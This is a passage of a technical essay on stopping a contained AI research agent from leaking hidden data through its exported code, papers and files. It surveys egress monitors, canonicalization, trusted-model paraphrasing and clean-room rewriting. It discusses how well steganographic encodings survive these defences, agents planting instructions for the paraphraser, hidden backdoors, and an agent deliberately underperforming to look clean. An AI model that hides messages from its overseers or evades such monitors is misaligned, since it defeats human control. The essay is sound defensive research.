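In a reproducible build, the same source, tools and instructions always produce the same bytes. Ordinary builds often don't, because the tools record the time, the folder name or the order in which the disk listed the files. Once developers make those details constant, anyone can rebuild the program and compare the results, so operators could even accept the agent's own compiled file after checking that it matches their rebuild. But the source must include everything that goes into the build. If the agent picks the compiler options and the versions of 40 libraries, those are free choices too.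 A malicious program can also have a reproducible build.

### A monitor for outgoing text

Alfredo Metere built several of these steps into the monitor for agents' outgoing traffic described in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*. For text, it has ten stages:

1. A canonicalizer removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and sorts structured fields.
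2. A taint tracker blocks passwords and other values marked as sensitive.
3. An entropy scanner estimates how much hidden data a message could hold and charges it to a running account.
4. A replay sentinel flags messages that repeat an earlier one with cosmetic changes.
5. A "noise injector" collapses runs of spaces and punctuation, so it canonicalizes despite its name.
6. A semantic scrambler replaces synonyms, contractions and passive or active phrasing with one standard choice.
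7. As an alternative to the sixth stage, a language model rephrases the whole message.
8. A timing scrambler delays each message by a random amount.
9. A behavioural stage limits the rate and volume of messages and can release them at a fixed pace.
10. An optional service sends filler messages.

Each stage can pass, rewrite, delay or cancel a message, and no later stage can undo a cancellation. If a stage crashes while enforcing its rules, the monitor cancels the message. The canonicalizer comes first so that later stages work on normalized text. The scanner comes before the stages that change wording or punctuation because it must measure what the message could have carried without those changes.

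To estimate residual capacity, Metere wrote an encoder and a matching decoder for each channel. The encoder hides a random bit X in a harmless message, the monitor processes the message, and the decoder outputs its guess Y. After many bits, the frequencies of the four possible pairs give an estimate of the mutual information I(X; Y). This estimate tends to be too high, because some guesses match by luck. Metere therefore subtracts the Miller–Madow correction

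(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

where N is the number of pairs, and r and c are the numbers of different values that X and Y take. Negative results count as zero. For 1,000 pairs with two values each, the correction is about 0.0007 bits.

A simpler method calculates the capacity from the decoder's accuracy, using the formula 1 − h(p) for random switching. Metere rejects this because it can make a closed channel look slightly open. If a decoder guesses blindly and gets 55 of 100 bits right, the formula gives 0.007 bits per place. A decoder that always outputs the same bit has exactly zero mutual information, whatever its accuracy.

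Metere ran 20 trials for each channel and setting. By default, only the canonicalizer and the taint tracker act on messages, while the other stages log what they would have done. Under full enforcement, every stage acts.

| Where the encoder hid the data | Capacity removed by default | Capacity removed under full enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width and other invisible characters | 100% | 100% |
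| Variation selectors (invisible codes that choose a character's appearance) | 100% | 100% |
| Controls for text direction | 100% | 100% |
| Look-alike letters | 100% | 100% |
| Order of structured fields | 100% | 100% |
| Number of spaces | 0% | 100% |
| Repeated punctuation | 0% | 100% |
| Choice of synonyms | 0% | 100% |
| Blobs of encoded data | 0% | 100% |
| Time between messages | – | 100% |

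The default setting closes the five channels that Metere considers safe to close without losing anything a reader would see. The next four stayed fully open, although the monitor flagged the message in every trial. Metere reports a mean reduction of 60.2 percent by default over eleven channels, compared with 100 percent under full enforcement. The nine channels with a default figure in the table average 55.6 percent.

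Metere makes the default lenient because strict rules would damage ordinary traffic from the first day. Operators of a contained agent have less reason to be lenient, since research exports are rarely urgent and someone can repair a damaged file. But they can't apply every rule to every artifact. Python uses indentation to group statements, for example, so collapsing spaces would break a Python program. The sanitizer first has to identify the artifact's type and then apply the rules for that type.

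Timing channels are easier to close in research than in conversation. In Metere's tests, rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the channel open, while releasing messages at a fixed pace closed it. A fixed pace would annoy someone chatting with an agent, but a laboratory could release its exports once a week with little disruption.

In a separate test of 40 trials per channel, Metere ran four encodings through the semantic scrambler alone. Two used synonyms, one used contractions and one used active or passive voice. The decoder recovered nearly every bit without the scrambler, but its accuracy fell to 51.6 percent with it, close to chance. This is good evidence that the scrambler works on the word lists and constructions it covers. Metere acknowledges that no finite set of rules can cover every habit of phrasing, and offers rewording by a model as the stronger alternative.

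These figures cover only encoders that Metere built, so they are lower bounds on what a determined agent could get through. Metere's company, Enclawed, sells a product that includes the monitor. The figures also do not show how much honest content survived. When the monitor cancels a message, the decoder receives an empty text and the test records the channel as closed, so a score of 100 percent can mean the monitor blocked the message instead of cleaning it.

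### Exporting files from secret networks

Governments have long had to move files out of secret networks without letting other data out with them. They use cross domain solutions, systems that control what passes between networks with different levels of trust. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) recommends converting files to a standard format and then validating them against a schema, a precise description of what a valid file may contain. It also describes content disarm and reconstruction, in which the system takes apart a file and any files embedded in it, removes whatever does not conform to each format's specification, and builds clean files from the rest.

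Current Australian rules require both conversion and validation for exports. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) gives examples of conversion, such as turning spreadsheets into comma-separated values and PDFs into plain text. It treats sanitisation as a separate step and uses the term more narrowly than elsewhere in this subject, to mean removing active content, such as macros, while leaving the file as intact as possible. In *Content Filtering* (2025), New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, calls sanitisation less secure than conversion and reserves it for files that cannot suitably be converted.

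Most of these examples were designed to stop malicious files, and some work better than others against hidden messages. Converting a presentation to images disables macros but preserves the exact position of every box, which the agent chose. Converting a PDF to plain text removes many more of the agent's choices. For contained agents, operators should prefer the conversion that allows the fewest different outputs for the same content.

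Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) stresses checking data after it has been converted. Its *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written for industrial control systems, advises admitting only data whose structure and values match a known good pattern. If a field contains encoded data, the checker should decode it and validate the contents, not just the length. For a cross domain system, the NCSC also expects hardware to verify the structure of untrusted content before any software on the trusted side parses it. A malformed file can exploit a flaw in a complicated parser and take over the machine meant to clean it, while hardware that checks a simple format gives an attacker much less to exploit.

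Conversion and checking are separate steps because the converter has to handle complicated input, so it might fail or fall under an attacker's control, while the checker only has to recognize whether the output is valid. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a vendor's brochure, summarizes an earlier NCSC pattern for imports, which first transforms complex files into simple ones and then verifies both their syntax and their meaning. The US defence research agency DARPA addressed the complexity of the formats themselves. Its *Safe Documents* programme set out to find simpler subsets of existing formats that keep their essential functions, and to build reliable translators into those subsets.

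The NCSC replaced much of its older guidance with *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), which is meant for organizations that expect targeted attacks by people able to exploit unknown flaws. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the new approach treats a transfer between domains as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in the data step by step, and the NCSC is phasing out its separate patterns for import and export.

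For exports from secret and top secret systems, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) requires a trustworthy source, which can be an authorized person or service, to review and digitally sign the data. With a contained agent, the reviewer should sign the sanitized copy, since any later change would invalidate the signature. The Directorate warns in its guidance on fundamentals that people are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help. It also acknowledges that a system that handles complex files can only reduce the bandwidth of hidden channels, because there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data among valid data.

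### Where standard forms run out

No sanitizer can compute a complete canonical form for programs, meaning a form that two programs share exactly when they behave identically. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a second program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "done". We could then compare its canonical form with that of a program that runs forever and prints nothing. The two forms would match exactly when P never finishes, so the comparison would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

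Code has only partial canonical forms. A sanitizer can recognize that two programs differ only in spacing, but it will miss many cases where two programs do the same calculation by different methods. Partial forms are still useful because layout and naming account for many of the free choices in a typical program. However, operators cannot count the remaining choices just by listing the sanitizer's rules.

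Sorting has another limit, which is that an agent can influence an order computed from content if it can still vary that content. This applies even when the sanitizer sorts by hash, a short fingerprint computed from each file's bytes. Metere uses this method to close a channel in the order of several images, and argues that the agent would have to break the hash function to control the order. The sanitizer should therefore canonicalize the items before it sorts them, and preferably sort by something the agent did not choose, such as the established names of the benchmarks.

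### The training script

The training script in the running example has 2,000 lines of Python. The table below gives illustrative figures, in bits, for the script's free choices, assuming the operators have already assigned the random seed.

| Free choice | Unsanitized | Canonicalized at export | Canonicalized before the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, one two-way choice per line | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
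| 300 comments, one bit each | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 names with four options each | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Order of 25 imported libraries | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of 40 functions | 159 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 pairs of statements in either order | 150 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 progress messages with four wordings each | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 passages with two ways to code them | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 20 settings with eight equally good values each | 60 | 60 | 60 |
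| Total | 3,853 | 610 | 360 |

The middle column is higher than the last because the script has to match the other artifacts. Checkpoints commonly store a model's numbers under the layer names used in the script, so if the sanitizer renames the layers at export, the script can no longer load the checkpoint. In the example, 100 of the 400 names are of this kind. Some statements also look independent but draw from the same random number generator. Before the run, two lines that set up different parts of the model could have gone in either order and served recipients equally well. Swapping them after the run gives each part different starting values, so the script would no longer reproduce the published results exactly.

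Operators can avoid both problems by canonicalizing the script before the final training run and using the canonical version to produce the checkpoint and results table. If the agent has already run the experiment, this requires another training run. Operators should also compare short runs of the original and canonical scripts inside the environment to catch the sanitizer's mistakes. They should expect different starting values where the sanitizer reordered random draws, but a crash or a clear change in accuracy is a reason to stop.

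More than half of the remaining 360 bits come from the choice between equivalent ways of coding the same step, and removing them would require someone other than the agent to write the code. Operators can reduce the problem by following the governments' preference for simple formats. If they maintain a standard training program, the agent needs to supply only a settings file and the 100 or so lines that implement its new method. The settings file can follow a strict schema that lists a few permitted values for each entry. The 100 lines are still a program that will run on other people's machines, but they are few enough for a person to read closely.

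## Paraphrasing papers and reports with a trusted model

Converting a paper to a canonical form can remove the agent's free choices in spacing and layout, but few of its choices in wording, because no exact rule determines which English sentences are equivalent. Operators can instead have a trusted model restate the paper in its own words, and release only the restatement. If the new wording depends only on what the paper reports, the agent's phrasing has no effect on it. In practice, some of the agent's choices still carry over, and how many depends largely on how closely the trusted model follows the original.

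### The procedure

1. The sanitizer converts the paper to plain text and canonicalizes the characters. It replaces numbers, equations and references with placeholders, since rewording could corrupt them.
2. The trusted model reads the text and writes a restatement. It runs in a fresh session, without tools or network access, and sees nothing else that the agent wrote.
3. A second copy of the trusted model, or a person, lists the claims in both versions and flags any that the restatement omits, adds or changes.
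4. The sanitizer fills in the placeholders from separately sanitized copies, typesets the restatement in a standard template and releases it. The original stays inside the environment.

If the check finds an error, the trusted model should try again without the agent's help. An agent that can reject restatements until it gets one it likes can pass information through its choice, up to three bits if it chooses among eight. If only the agent knows what an ambiguous sentence meant, the operators can ask it a yes-or-no question, since the answer conveys at most one bit.

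### How much of the draft to keep

The least drastic method is to reword the paper sentence by sentence. This preserves the agent's order, examples and emphasis.

The trusted model can rewrite a paper from an outline in two sessions. The first session reduces the paper to a list of claims and the evidence for each. The second, which never sees the paper, writes a new one from the list and puts the points in a standard order. The research agent still chooses the claims and evidence, because the list comes from its paper.

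The most restrictive approach is a questionnaire that the operators write before the research begins. For the new training method, the questions might cover what it changes, how much computation it saves and on which benchmarks, and where it fails. The trusted model answers them from the paper, and recipients see only the answers.

The table below gives illustrative figures, in bits, for the 6,000-word paper, assuming that the trusted model's wording depends only on the content it has to keep.

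| Free choice | Agent's draft | Sentence by sentence | From an outline | Fixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of 240 sentences | 240 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of ten points in the discussion | 22 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 optional remarks, each in or out | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Four benchmarks out of 20 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 294 | 54 | 32 | 12 |

The right approach depends on how much of the original must be preserved. A company deciding whether to adopt the training method may need only the answers to a questionnaire, while researchers who want to know why it works need the argument. A questionnaire also leaves out anything the operators did not think to ask about.

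### What survives a paraphrase

The zeros in the table's first row are an ideal. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measures how close a real paraphraser comes to it. The paper is concerned with a model that hides its reasoning from its overseers, but the test works equally well for exports. An encoder hid random bits in the answer to a question, a paraphraser reworded the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the bits. An automated judge scored the answer before and after paraphrasing, so that neither the encoder nor the paraphraser could succeed by writing nonsense.

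In most of the experiments, the encoder used GPT-4 and the paraphraser was the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Roger and Greenblatt wanted a paraphraser too weak to read the hidden message, since a model that can read a message might also preserve it. They estimated capacity with the formula

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

where n is the number of hidden bits and f is how often the decoder recovers all of them. A four-bit message that survives half the time has a capacity of about 1.05 bits, not two, because the receiver cannot tell the good copies from the bad ones. The formula assumes that a message either survives whole or becomes completely scrambled, so it gives too low a figure when parts of messages survive.

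Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited their best encoding scheme to an average of three bits per kilobyte. At six characters a word, including the space, the 6,000-word paper is about 36 kilobytes, so this rate would allow about 108 bits. That is less than half of what the unsanitized wording could carry, but nearly enough for a 128-bit key.

Roger and Greenblatt considered their estimate conservative because their encoders were programs that could call a language model as often as needed, which made the encoders more capable than the models of 2023 were on their own. A contained agent today can write and run such programs itself, so the estimate no longer has that margin of safety.

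They also point out that some content is very hard to paraphrase. If an agent coins an acronym, the paraphraser may be unable to tell whether it is an established term, and will copy it to be safe. They suggest giving low scores to text that looks suspiciously hard to reword. For research papers, the operators can name new methods themselves.

The paraphraser's instructions make a large difference. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, trained a model to hide one bit in summaries of loan applications. They used six encodings, two each in format, wording and meaning. A mild paraphraser was told to reword the summary but keep its structure and every detail. A thorough one was told to disrupt any hidden channel while keeping the meaning. The table shows how often a decoder trained on each encoding got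 the bit right.

| Where the bit was | No paraphrase | Mild paraphraser | Thorough paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

Blind guessing would score about 50 percent, so the thorough paraphraser did much better on format and wording, but it damaged the content of 16 percent of the summaries, compared with 3 percent for the mild one. The score of 38 percent is worse for the defender than 50 would be, because a confederate who knows that the decoder is usually wrong can reverse its answers and be right 62 percent of the time. Strict canonicalization before the paraphrase should remove most format encodings, but neither paraphraser removed much of what was encoded in the meaning, since both had instructions to preserve it.

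In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that information carried by the reasoning rather than its wording survives ordinary paraphrase. As a defence, they told the paraphraser which habit of reasoning carried the message and instructed it to flatten that habit. In tests with three open models, this reduced the share of messages that arrived complete by 58 to 72 percentage points, in one case from 99 percent to 41 percent. However, someone has to know or guess the habit first. Rewriting from an outline may have some of the same effect without that knowledge because it discards much of the step-by-step reasoning, but it still keeps the agent's conclusions.

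### Rewriting everything or only what looks suspicious

Rewriting takes effort and can harm honest text. Rewriting only the papers that a detector flags reduces both problems but gives less protection than rewriting every paper. The experiments in *STEGOGUARD-LM* measured how much protection is lost.

The researchers generated 160 honest answers with two open models, on ten topics and at two lengths. They made versions that hid a message in the choice among likely next words, in the choice of synonyms, or in invisible characters. They kept only versions that a decoder could read perfectly before any defence was applied. All three methods worked on 104 answers, so the main test used those clean originals and their three altered versions, 416 texts in total.

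The detector combined 17 measures of each text, most of them based on the probabilities that two small language models assigned to its words. A separate scanner looked for invisible characters. The researchers tested the detector on topics it had not seen in training, at two settings. They chose one to flag only 1 percent of clean texts and the other to strike the best balance between missed messages and false alarms. A small language model rewrote the texts, with instructions to change the wording and sentence structure but preserve the facts.

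| Out of 104 texts of each kind | Rewrite everything | Sensitive detector | Low-false-alarm detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Clean texts altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

All three columns used the same rewriter. It prevented full recovery of nearly every synonym message it received, but the low-false-alarm detector sent it only one. Swapping a few synonyms barely changes how probable a text looks. Given one clean text and one with a synonym message, the detector rated the second more suspicious only about 73 percent of the time.

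These texts and their hidden messages were short, with only one to four bits per message in the case of synonyms. A long paper gives an agent more room to repeat a message, so more messages could survive paraphrasing. Part of a message could also get through even when the decoder fails to recover the whole, although the evidence here is reassuring. When the decoder did return bits from rewritten next-word messages, 469 of 946 were correct, about what guessing would give.

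Operators of a contained agent should therefore rewrite every paper rather than depend on a detector that the agent may be able to evade. A chat service has reason to avoid altering a third of its honest answers, but a laboratory that rewrites everything has already accepted that honest text will be altered. The researchers also simulated an attacker that could switch hiding methods after a failure. It got more bits past the sensitive detector than one that could not switch, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

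Randomizing the rewrites did not help. Synonym messages survived 10 of 312 randomized rewrites, compared with one of 104 when the rewriter always chose its most likely wording. Seven of the 104 messages survived at least one of three randomized rewrites. This is a good reason to release only one restatement of each paper, since every additional version gives a confederate another chance to recover the message.

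### The steganographic gap

Counting the bits that a decoder recovers gives no indication of how useful they are. Anwar and colleagues propose a measure that does. They have two readers attempt a task, first without a text and then with it. The receiver knows the code. The sentinel is equally able but does not know it. The steganographic gap is how much more the receiver gains from the text:

gap = (receiver's score with the text − receiver's score without it) − (sentinel's score with the text − sentinel's score without it)

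If the gap is positive, the text contains something useful that only the receiver can extract. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalized gap, which is 0 when both readers gain equally and 1 when only the receiver gains.

The two readers need equal ability because a weaker sentinel distorts the result. In one test on school mathematics, fully readable reasoning raised a weak sentinel's accuracy by 78 percentage points and a stronger receiver's by 59, because the weak model had more to learn. The receiver's gain minus the sentinel's was therefore negative, even though nothing was hidden in the text. A sentinel that struggles with ordinary text can cause the opposite error, where the text appears to have hidden content.

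Anwar and colleagues then trained a paraphraser to shrink the gap. The receiver was a small model that had learned to solve puzzles about a series of coin flips using code words for heads and tails. Its written reasoning raised its own accuracy by 51 points but a sentinel's by only 3.5, for a normalized gap of 0.93. They rewarded the paraphraser for shrinking the gap and penalized it whenever the receiver could solve a puzzle from the original reasoning but not from the paraphrase. After training, the normalized gap was 0.06. Another paraphraser, trained with the penalty but not the reward, left it at 0.91.

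The successful paraphraser translated the hidden content into plain English rather than destroying it. The receiver still gained 51 points, while the sentinel's gain rose to 48. This is useful for overseers who want to read a model's reasoning, but it makes the paraphraser unsuitable as the last step before export, where it would release a hidden password in readable form. Operators could use such a model inside the environment to expose hidden content to inspectors, and a separate one to produce the released version. They could also try to train a paraphraser to lower the receiver's gain without harming answers to legitimate questions, which was not the objective in this experiment.

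Operators can also use the gap to test a sanitizer. In the loan experiment, paraphrasing barely changed the gap for the two encodings that hid the bit in the text's meaning, which correctly indicated that the bit had survived. But the test needs a receiver that knows the code and tries its best. A contained agent in that role could deliberately do badly to make its text seem free of hidden content. The operators also have to pick a task for which the hidden content is useful. When Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in mathematical reasoning but left the numbers readable, the gap was close to zero when the task was solving the problems and large when it was spotting remarks hidden among the words.

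### Repeated edits and watermarks

Research on watermarks offers a theoretical argument that enough rewriting should remove any hidden message. A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer plants in a model's output to recognize it later. Someone trying to erase a watermark is in much the same position as a sanitizer, because neither has the secret key or knows where the signal is. Evidence that watermarks are fragile therefore suggests that operators can remove hidden messages too.

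Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that repeated edits erase any watermark under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can check whether an edited text is still as good as the original. The second is that the attacker has an editing tool that often preserves quality and, over many edits, can get from any good text to any other. The attacker makes a small change, such as replacing a few words, keeps it if the text is still good enough, and repeats. After enough steps, the result no longer depends on the starting text, so the watermark is gone.

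The number of steps grows in proportion to 1/(1 − g), where g, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the process forgets its starting point. A g of 0.99 requires about ten times as many steps as a g of 0.9. For real text, g is impossible to compute because it depends on the probability of moving between every pair of possible texts.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on three watermarks in text from a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The average detection scores fell from 3.5–8.2 standard deviations above the level for unmarked text to 0.7–1.6. GPT-4, as an independent judge, rated the edited texts only slightly worse.

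But their judge checks only quality, so someone cheating on a school essay can accept any other essay that would get the same grade, even if it says something different. A sanitizer also has to keep the findings, so it can choose only among papers that report the same ones, and the agent's choice of benchmarks survives. At the other extreme, Zhang and colleagues note that a question with only one good answer leaves no room for a watermark.

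Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions and found that neither held in practice. To see how quickly edits erase a text's origin, they took two answers to the same prompt, edited one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which answer the result came from. The model was wrong in only a few of 4,555 tests, and stronger models identified the origin in those. The best automated judge of quality scored 77 percent against human ratings on F1, a measure that is lowered by both false approvals and false rejections. The edits removed watermarks in 26 percent of attempts on average, but in only about 10 percent once people had ruled out texts that had become worse.

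Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small edits can reach every good text. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* a few words at a time would probably require passing through incoherent mixtures of the two, which a strict judge would reject. Good texts may therefore form separate islands. If there were 1,000 islands and a sanitizer's edits never crossed between them, the agent could still send about ten bits through its choice of island.

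The low success rate is less discouraging for sanitizers than for people who want to erase watermarks. A restated paper should still be recognizable as the same research, so it is not a failure if its origin can be traced. A watermark is also unusually hard to remove because it encodes only a single yes-or-no signal, and hundreds of words contribute to that signal. In a long hidden message, far less text supports each bit. The low success rate mainly matters for very short messages, which an agent could repeat throughout a paper.

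Larger edits don't fully solve the problem either. One of the tools paraphrased the whole document at each step, up to 100 times, and still removed the three watermarks only 44 to 46 percent of the time before the human review. These experiments used models from 2025 and earlier. Current models should edit and judge better, but operators may not be able to use the best ones because they need a paraphraser they can trust.

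### Attacks on the paraphraser

The contained agent writes everything the paraphraser reads, so it can try to control the paraphraser by planting instructions in the draft. It might instruct the trusted model to copy a passage word for word, which would preserve the agent's own phrasing, or to include a command for other AI systems that will read the paper.

The tests described above provide no evidence of resistance to such instructions. Roger and Greenblatt excluded these instructions because they assumed that developers would train the paraphraser after the other model was finished and could correct the paraphraser's weaknesses. *STEGOGUARD-LM* treats them as a separate problem because a planted instruction works by changing a model's behaviour, and there may be no message to decode.

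A paraphraser without tools or network access can do little except write a bad restatement, even if it obeys instructions from the agent. Operators can limit the damage further by giving each section of the paper to a fresh copy of the model, so that an instruction in one section cannot affect the rest. Rewriting from an outline also helps, because the model that writes the final text receives only a list of claims, and an instruction would have to be on that list to reach it.

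An ordinary program, which cannot follow instructions, can check for copying by counting how many pairs of neighbouring words in the restatement are absent from the original. In Anwar and colleagues' loan experiment, 27 to 54 percent of pairs were new after the mild paraphrase and 68 to 84 percent after the thorough one. A restatement with a far smaller share of new pairs than the paraphraser usually produces deserves a closer look. The check would miss a paraphraser that followed an instruction to prefer certain synonyms, so operators should also plant harmless instructions in test papers and see how often the paraphraser obeys.

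The paraphraser may also share the agent's habits without being instructed to. Two models from the same developer have often learned from similar text, so they may use the same phrases or be able to read the same codes. Anwar and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, then tested whether models could find a secret in the result. After 5,000 training examples, the trained copy found the secret 87 percent of the time, an ordinary GPT-4.1 80 percent, and GPT-5 only 30 percent. GPT-5 may have done worse because it is less closely related to the trained copy, but it also often returned an empty answer, possibly because of its safety training, so the comparison is weak evidence. Choosing a trusted model from another developer is still a sensible precaution.

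A more serious danger is an agent that can predict what the paraphraser will write, because it could choose its draft to get the paraphrase it wants. Operators should keep the paraphraser's weights out of the agent's environment, limit how many drafts the agent can submit, and have the paraphraser vary its wording using random numbers that the agent cannot see. Randomized rewrites did not help in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, but the attacker there could only choose from ready-made encodings and could not practice against the paraphraser.

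None of these measures guarantees that the paraphraser will resist manipulation, but a strict output format limits the leak if it does not. If recipients get only the answers to 20 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and a simple program rejects anything else, even an agent with complete control of the trusted model can send out at most 40 bits per paper. With the same control over a 6,000-word free-text restatement, it could send tens of thousands of bits.

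## Rewriting code from a specification

Canonicalization left 360 bits in the training script, mostly in choices between equivalent ways to code the same step. Re-implementation can remove the agent's choices. A trusted model or a person who has never seen the agent's code writes a new program from a description of what that code does. Recipients get only the new program, and the agent's code never leaves the sealed environment.

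### Keeping the original code from the new author

Formatting, refactoring and translation into another programming language all start from the agent's code, so they keep much of its structure. Two recent translations kept nearly all of it on purpose. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes translating part of a web browser into about 25,000 lines of Rust. The new code copies even the original's way of assigning registers, so that both versions give identical output. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having AI agents translate all 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and wanting the result to look as if a machine had converted it. Keeping the structure helps maintainers who know the old code, but a sanitizer that did the same would export most of the agent's choices of algorithm, order and structure.

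Models that see only a program's behaviour write code very different from the original. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 200 compiled programs with documentation but no source code, and asked them to rebuild each one. Unlike the human authors, the models favoured a single large file with long functions. The researchers also gave four of the models internet access but forbade cheating. A panel of AI judges flagged three of the four on 20 to 36 percent of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code. Operators should therefore make the agent's code inaccessible to whoever rewrites it, not just tell them to ignore it.

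The procedure comes from the personal computer industry, where engineers call it clean-room design. (Cleanroom software engineering, which Harlan Mills developed at IBM, is a separate method for preventing defects.) In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies and other companies wanted to sell compatible versions of IBM's BIOS, the built-in program that starts a PC, without infringing IBM's copyright. In a typical clean room, one team studies the original and writes a specification, a lawyer checks it for copyrighted material, and engineers who have had no contact with that team write new code from it. With a contained agent, the sanitizer does the lawyer's job, which is harder here because the people who studied IBM's program had no reason to hide messages in the specification.

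### The description as a bottleneck

The new program can carry no more of the agent's hidden message M than the description does:

I(M; new program) ≤ I(M; description)

Because sanitizing cannot increase mutual information, a program written from a description can carry no more information from the agent than the description does, as long as the new author receives nothing else from the agent. If the description can carry at most 20 bits, the same limit applies to a program written from it, even one of 10,000 lines. Operators can therefore concentrate on the free choices in the description, such as constants, thresholds, edge cases, test cases and recommended libraries.

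In the running example, suppose that the new training method comes down to a three-line update rule. The program applies it to every weight w in the model at every step, where the gradient g measures how fast the model's error grows as w increases:

1. m ← 0.9m + 0.1g
2. a ← 1 if m and g have the same sign, and 0.3184729 otherwise
3. w ← w − 0.001am

The first line keeps a running average of the gradients. The second shortens the step when the latest gradient points in the opposite direction to the average, and the third updates the weight. The table gives illustrative figures, in bits, for a description that contains this rule, its settings and some advice for programmers.

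| Free choice | Agent's description | What the operators do | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The constant 0.3184729 | 23 | Pick a value from their own tests | 0 |
| Six other settings with eight equally good values each | 18 | Use standard defaults | 0 |
| Ten edge cases with two options each | 10 | Stop with an error in every case | 0 |
| Five test cases out of 1,000 | 43 | Generate their own | 0 |
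| One of four equally good libraries | 2 | Use the one they already have | 0 |
| One of eight equally good variants of the rule | 3 | Leave it alone | 3 |
| Total | 99 | | 3 |

The constant looks suspicious because it has seven digits. Either the method needs that precision or the agent could have used the digits to hide up to 23 bits. Operators can check whether the method needs it by training small models with a range of values and comparing their accuracy. Suppose that accuracy, averaged over eight runs per value, is 71.0 percent at 0.1, between 72.4 and 72.5 at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 71.2 at 0.6. If single runs vary by about half a percentage point, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.25 points. The three middle values are then indistinguishable, so the method does not need the extra digits.

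The operators should then choose the value by a fixed rule, such as taking the middle of the flat range. If they rounded the agent's number to one digit instead, the agent could still encode about 1.6 bits by choosing between 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

If accuracy drops sharply on either side of 0.3184729, the digits matter, and the operators can search for the best value themselves and use that. This does not help if the agent designed the rest of the rule to make a chosen constant the best one, so operators should first simplify the equations and remove redundant factors. Such sensitivity would be surprising in a training method and a good reason to doubt that the method would work on other models.

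Sweeping one setting at a time can miss values that work only in combination. Testing two settings together, with eight values each, means trying 64 combinations instead of 16 separate values, so operators may choose to accept a few bits of information from the agent for settings that take many runs to test.

### Checking the new program against the old one

Operators can check the new program with differential testing. They bring it into the sealed environment, give it and the agent's program the same inputs, and compare the outputs. For the update rule, they can generate random weights, gradients and running averages, then compare the results of a single step. They should allow for small differences, because two correct programs can round numbers differently. These differences grow over a whole training run, so for full runs operators can only compare average accuracy. Kling used differential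 testing on a large scale, running the old and new versions side by side while browsing the web. Kling also ran 65,359 tests, which showed no regressions.

Property tests check rules that should hold for any input, and do not need the old program. In the example, reversing the signs of a weight, its gradient and its running average should reverse the sign of the new weight. A formal proof of equivalence covers every input. Algebra software can prove equivalence for a three-line rule in exact arithmetic, but no procedure can do so for all programs, for the same reason that no complete canonical form exists.

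The tests may be poor. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) finds that coding agents struggle to write strong test suites from specifications. When teams translate large programs, Anthropic advises them to confirm that their tests fail on deliberately broken code. Even good tests miss bugs. Bun's new version passed the project's entire test suite before the team adopted it, but 19 regressions surfaced afterwards.

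When a comparison fails, feedback about the failure can carry information from the agent to the new author without going through the description, because the agent wrote one of the two programs. If the operators run 1,000 tests and show the new author the old program's 32-bit output for each, the agent could send up to 32,000 bits through those outputs. If the author learns only whether each attempt passed, and has at most ten attempts, there are only 11 possible outcomes (success on one of the ten, or failure on all of them), which limits the leak to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Each attempt should also go to a fresh copy of the trusted model. People can inspect the detailed differences inside the environment, as long as they do not pass them on to the author.

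### What happens to planted flaws

If the agent has hidden a backdoor in its code, an author who has never seen the code cannot copy it. But operators can reintroduce the backdoor by requiring the rewritten program to match the original exactly. A translation as faithful as Kling's would reproduce a backdoor. Operators should require the programs to be equivalent only on the behaviour that the description covers.

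Re-implementing a program changes how much test coverage matters. Yang and colleagues found that their automatically generated tests ran about 82 percent of the lines of one popular program, jq, and 62 percent of another, the PHP interpreter. Developers' own tests covered similar shares. Such gaps are dangerous if the tested program is released, because the lines that never ran could contain a backdoor. With re-implementation, the old program stays in containment, so a feature that the tests missed, whether useful or malicious, may be missing from the new version. When a test reveals behaviour that the specification doesn't describe, someone should decide whether it belongs there before operators tell the new program's author to match it.

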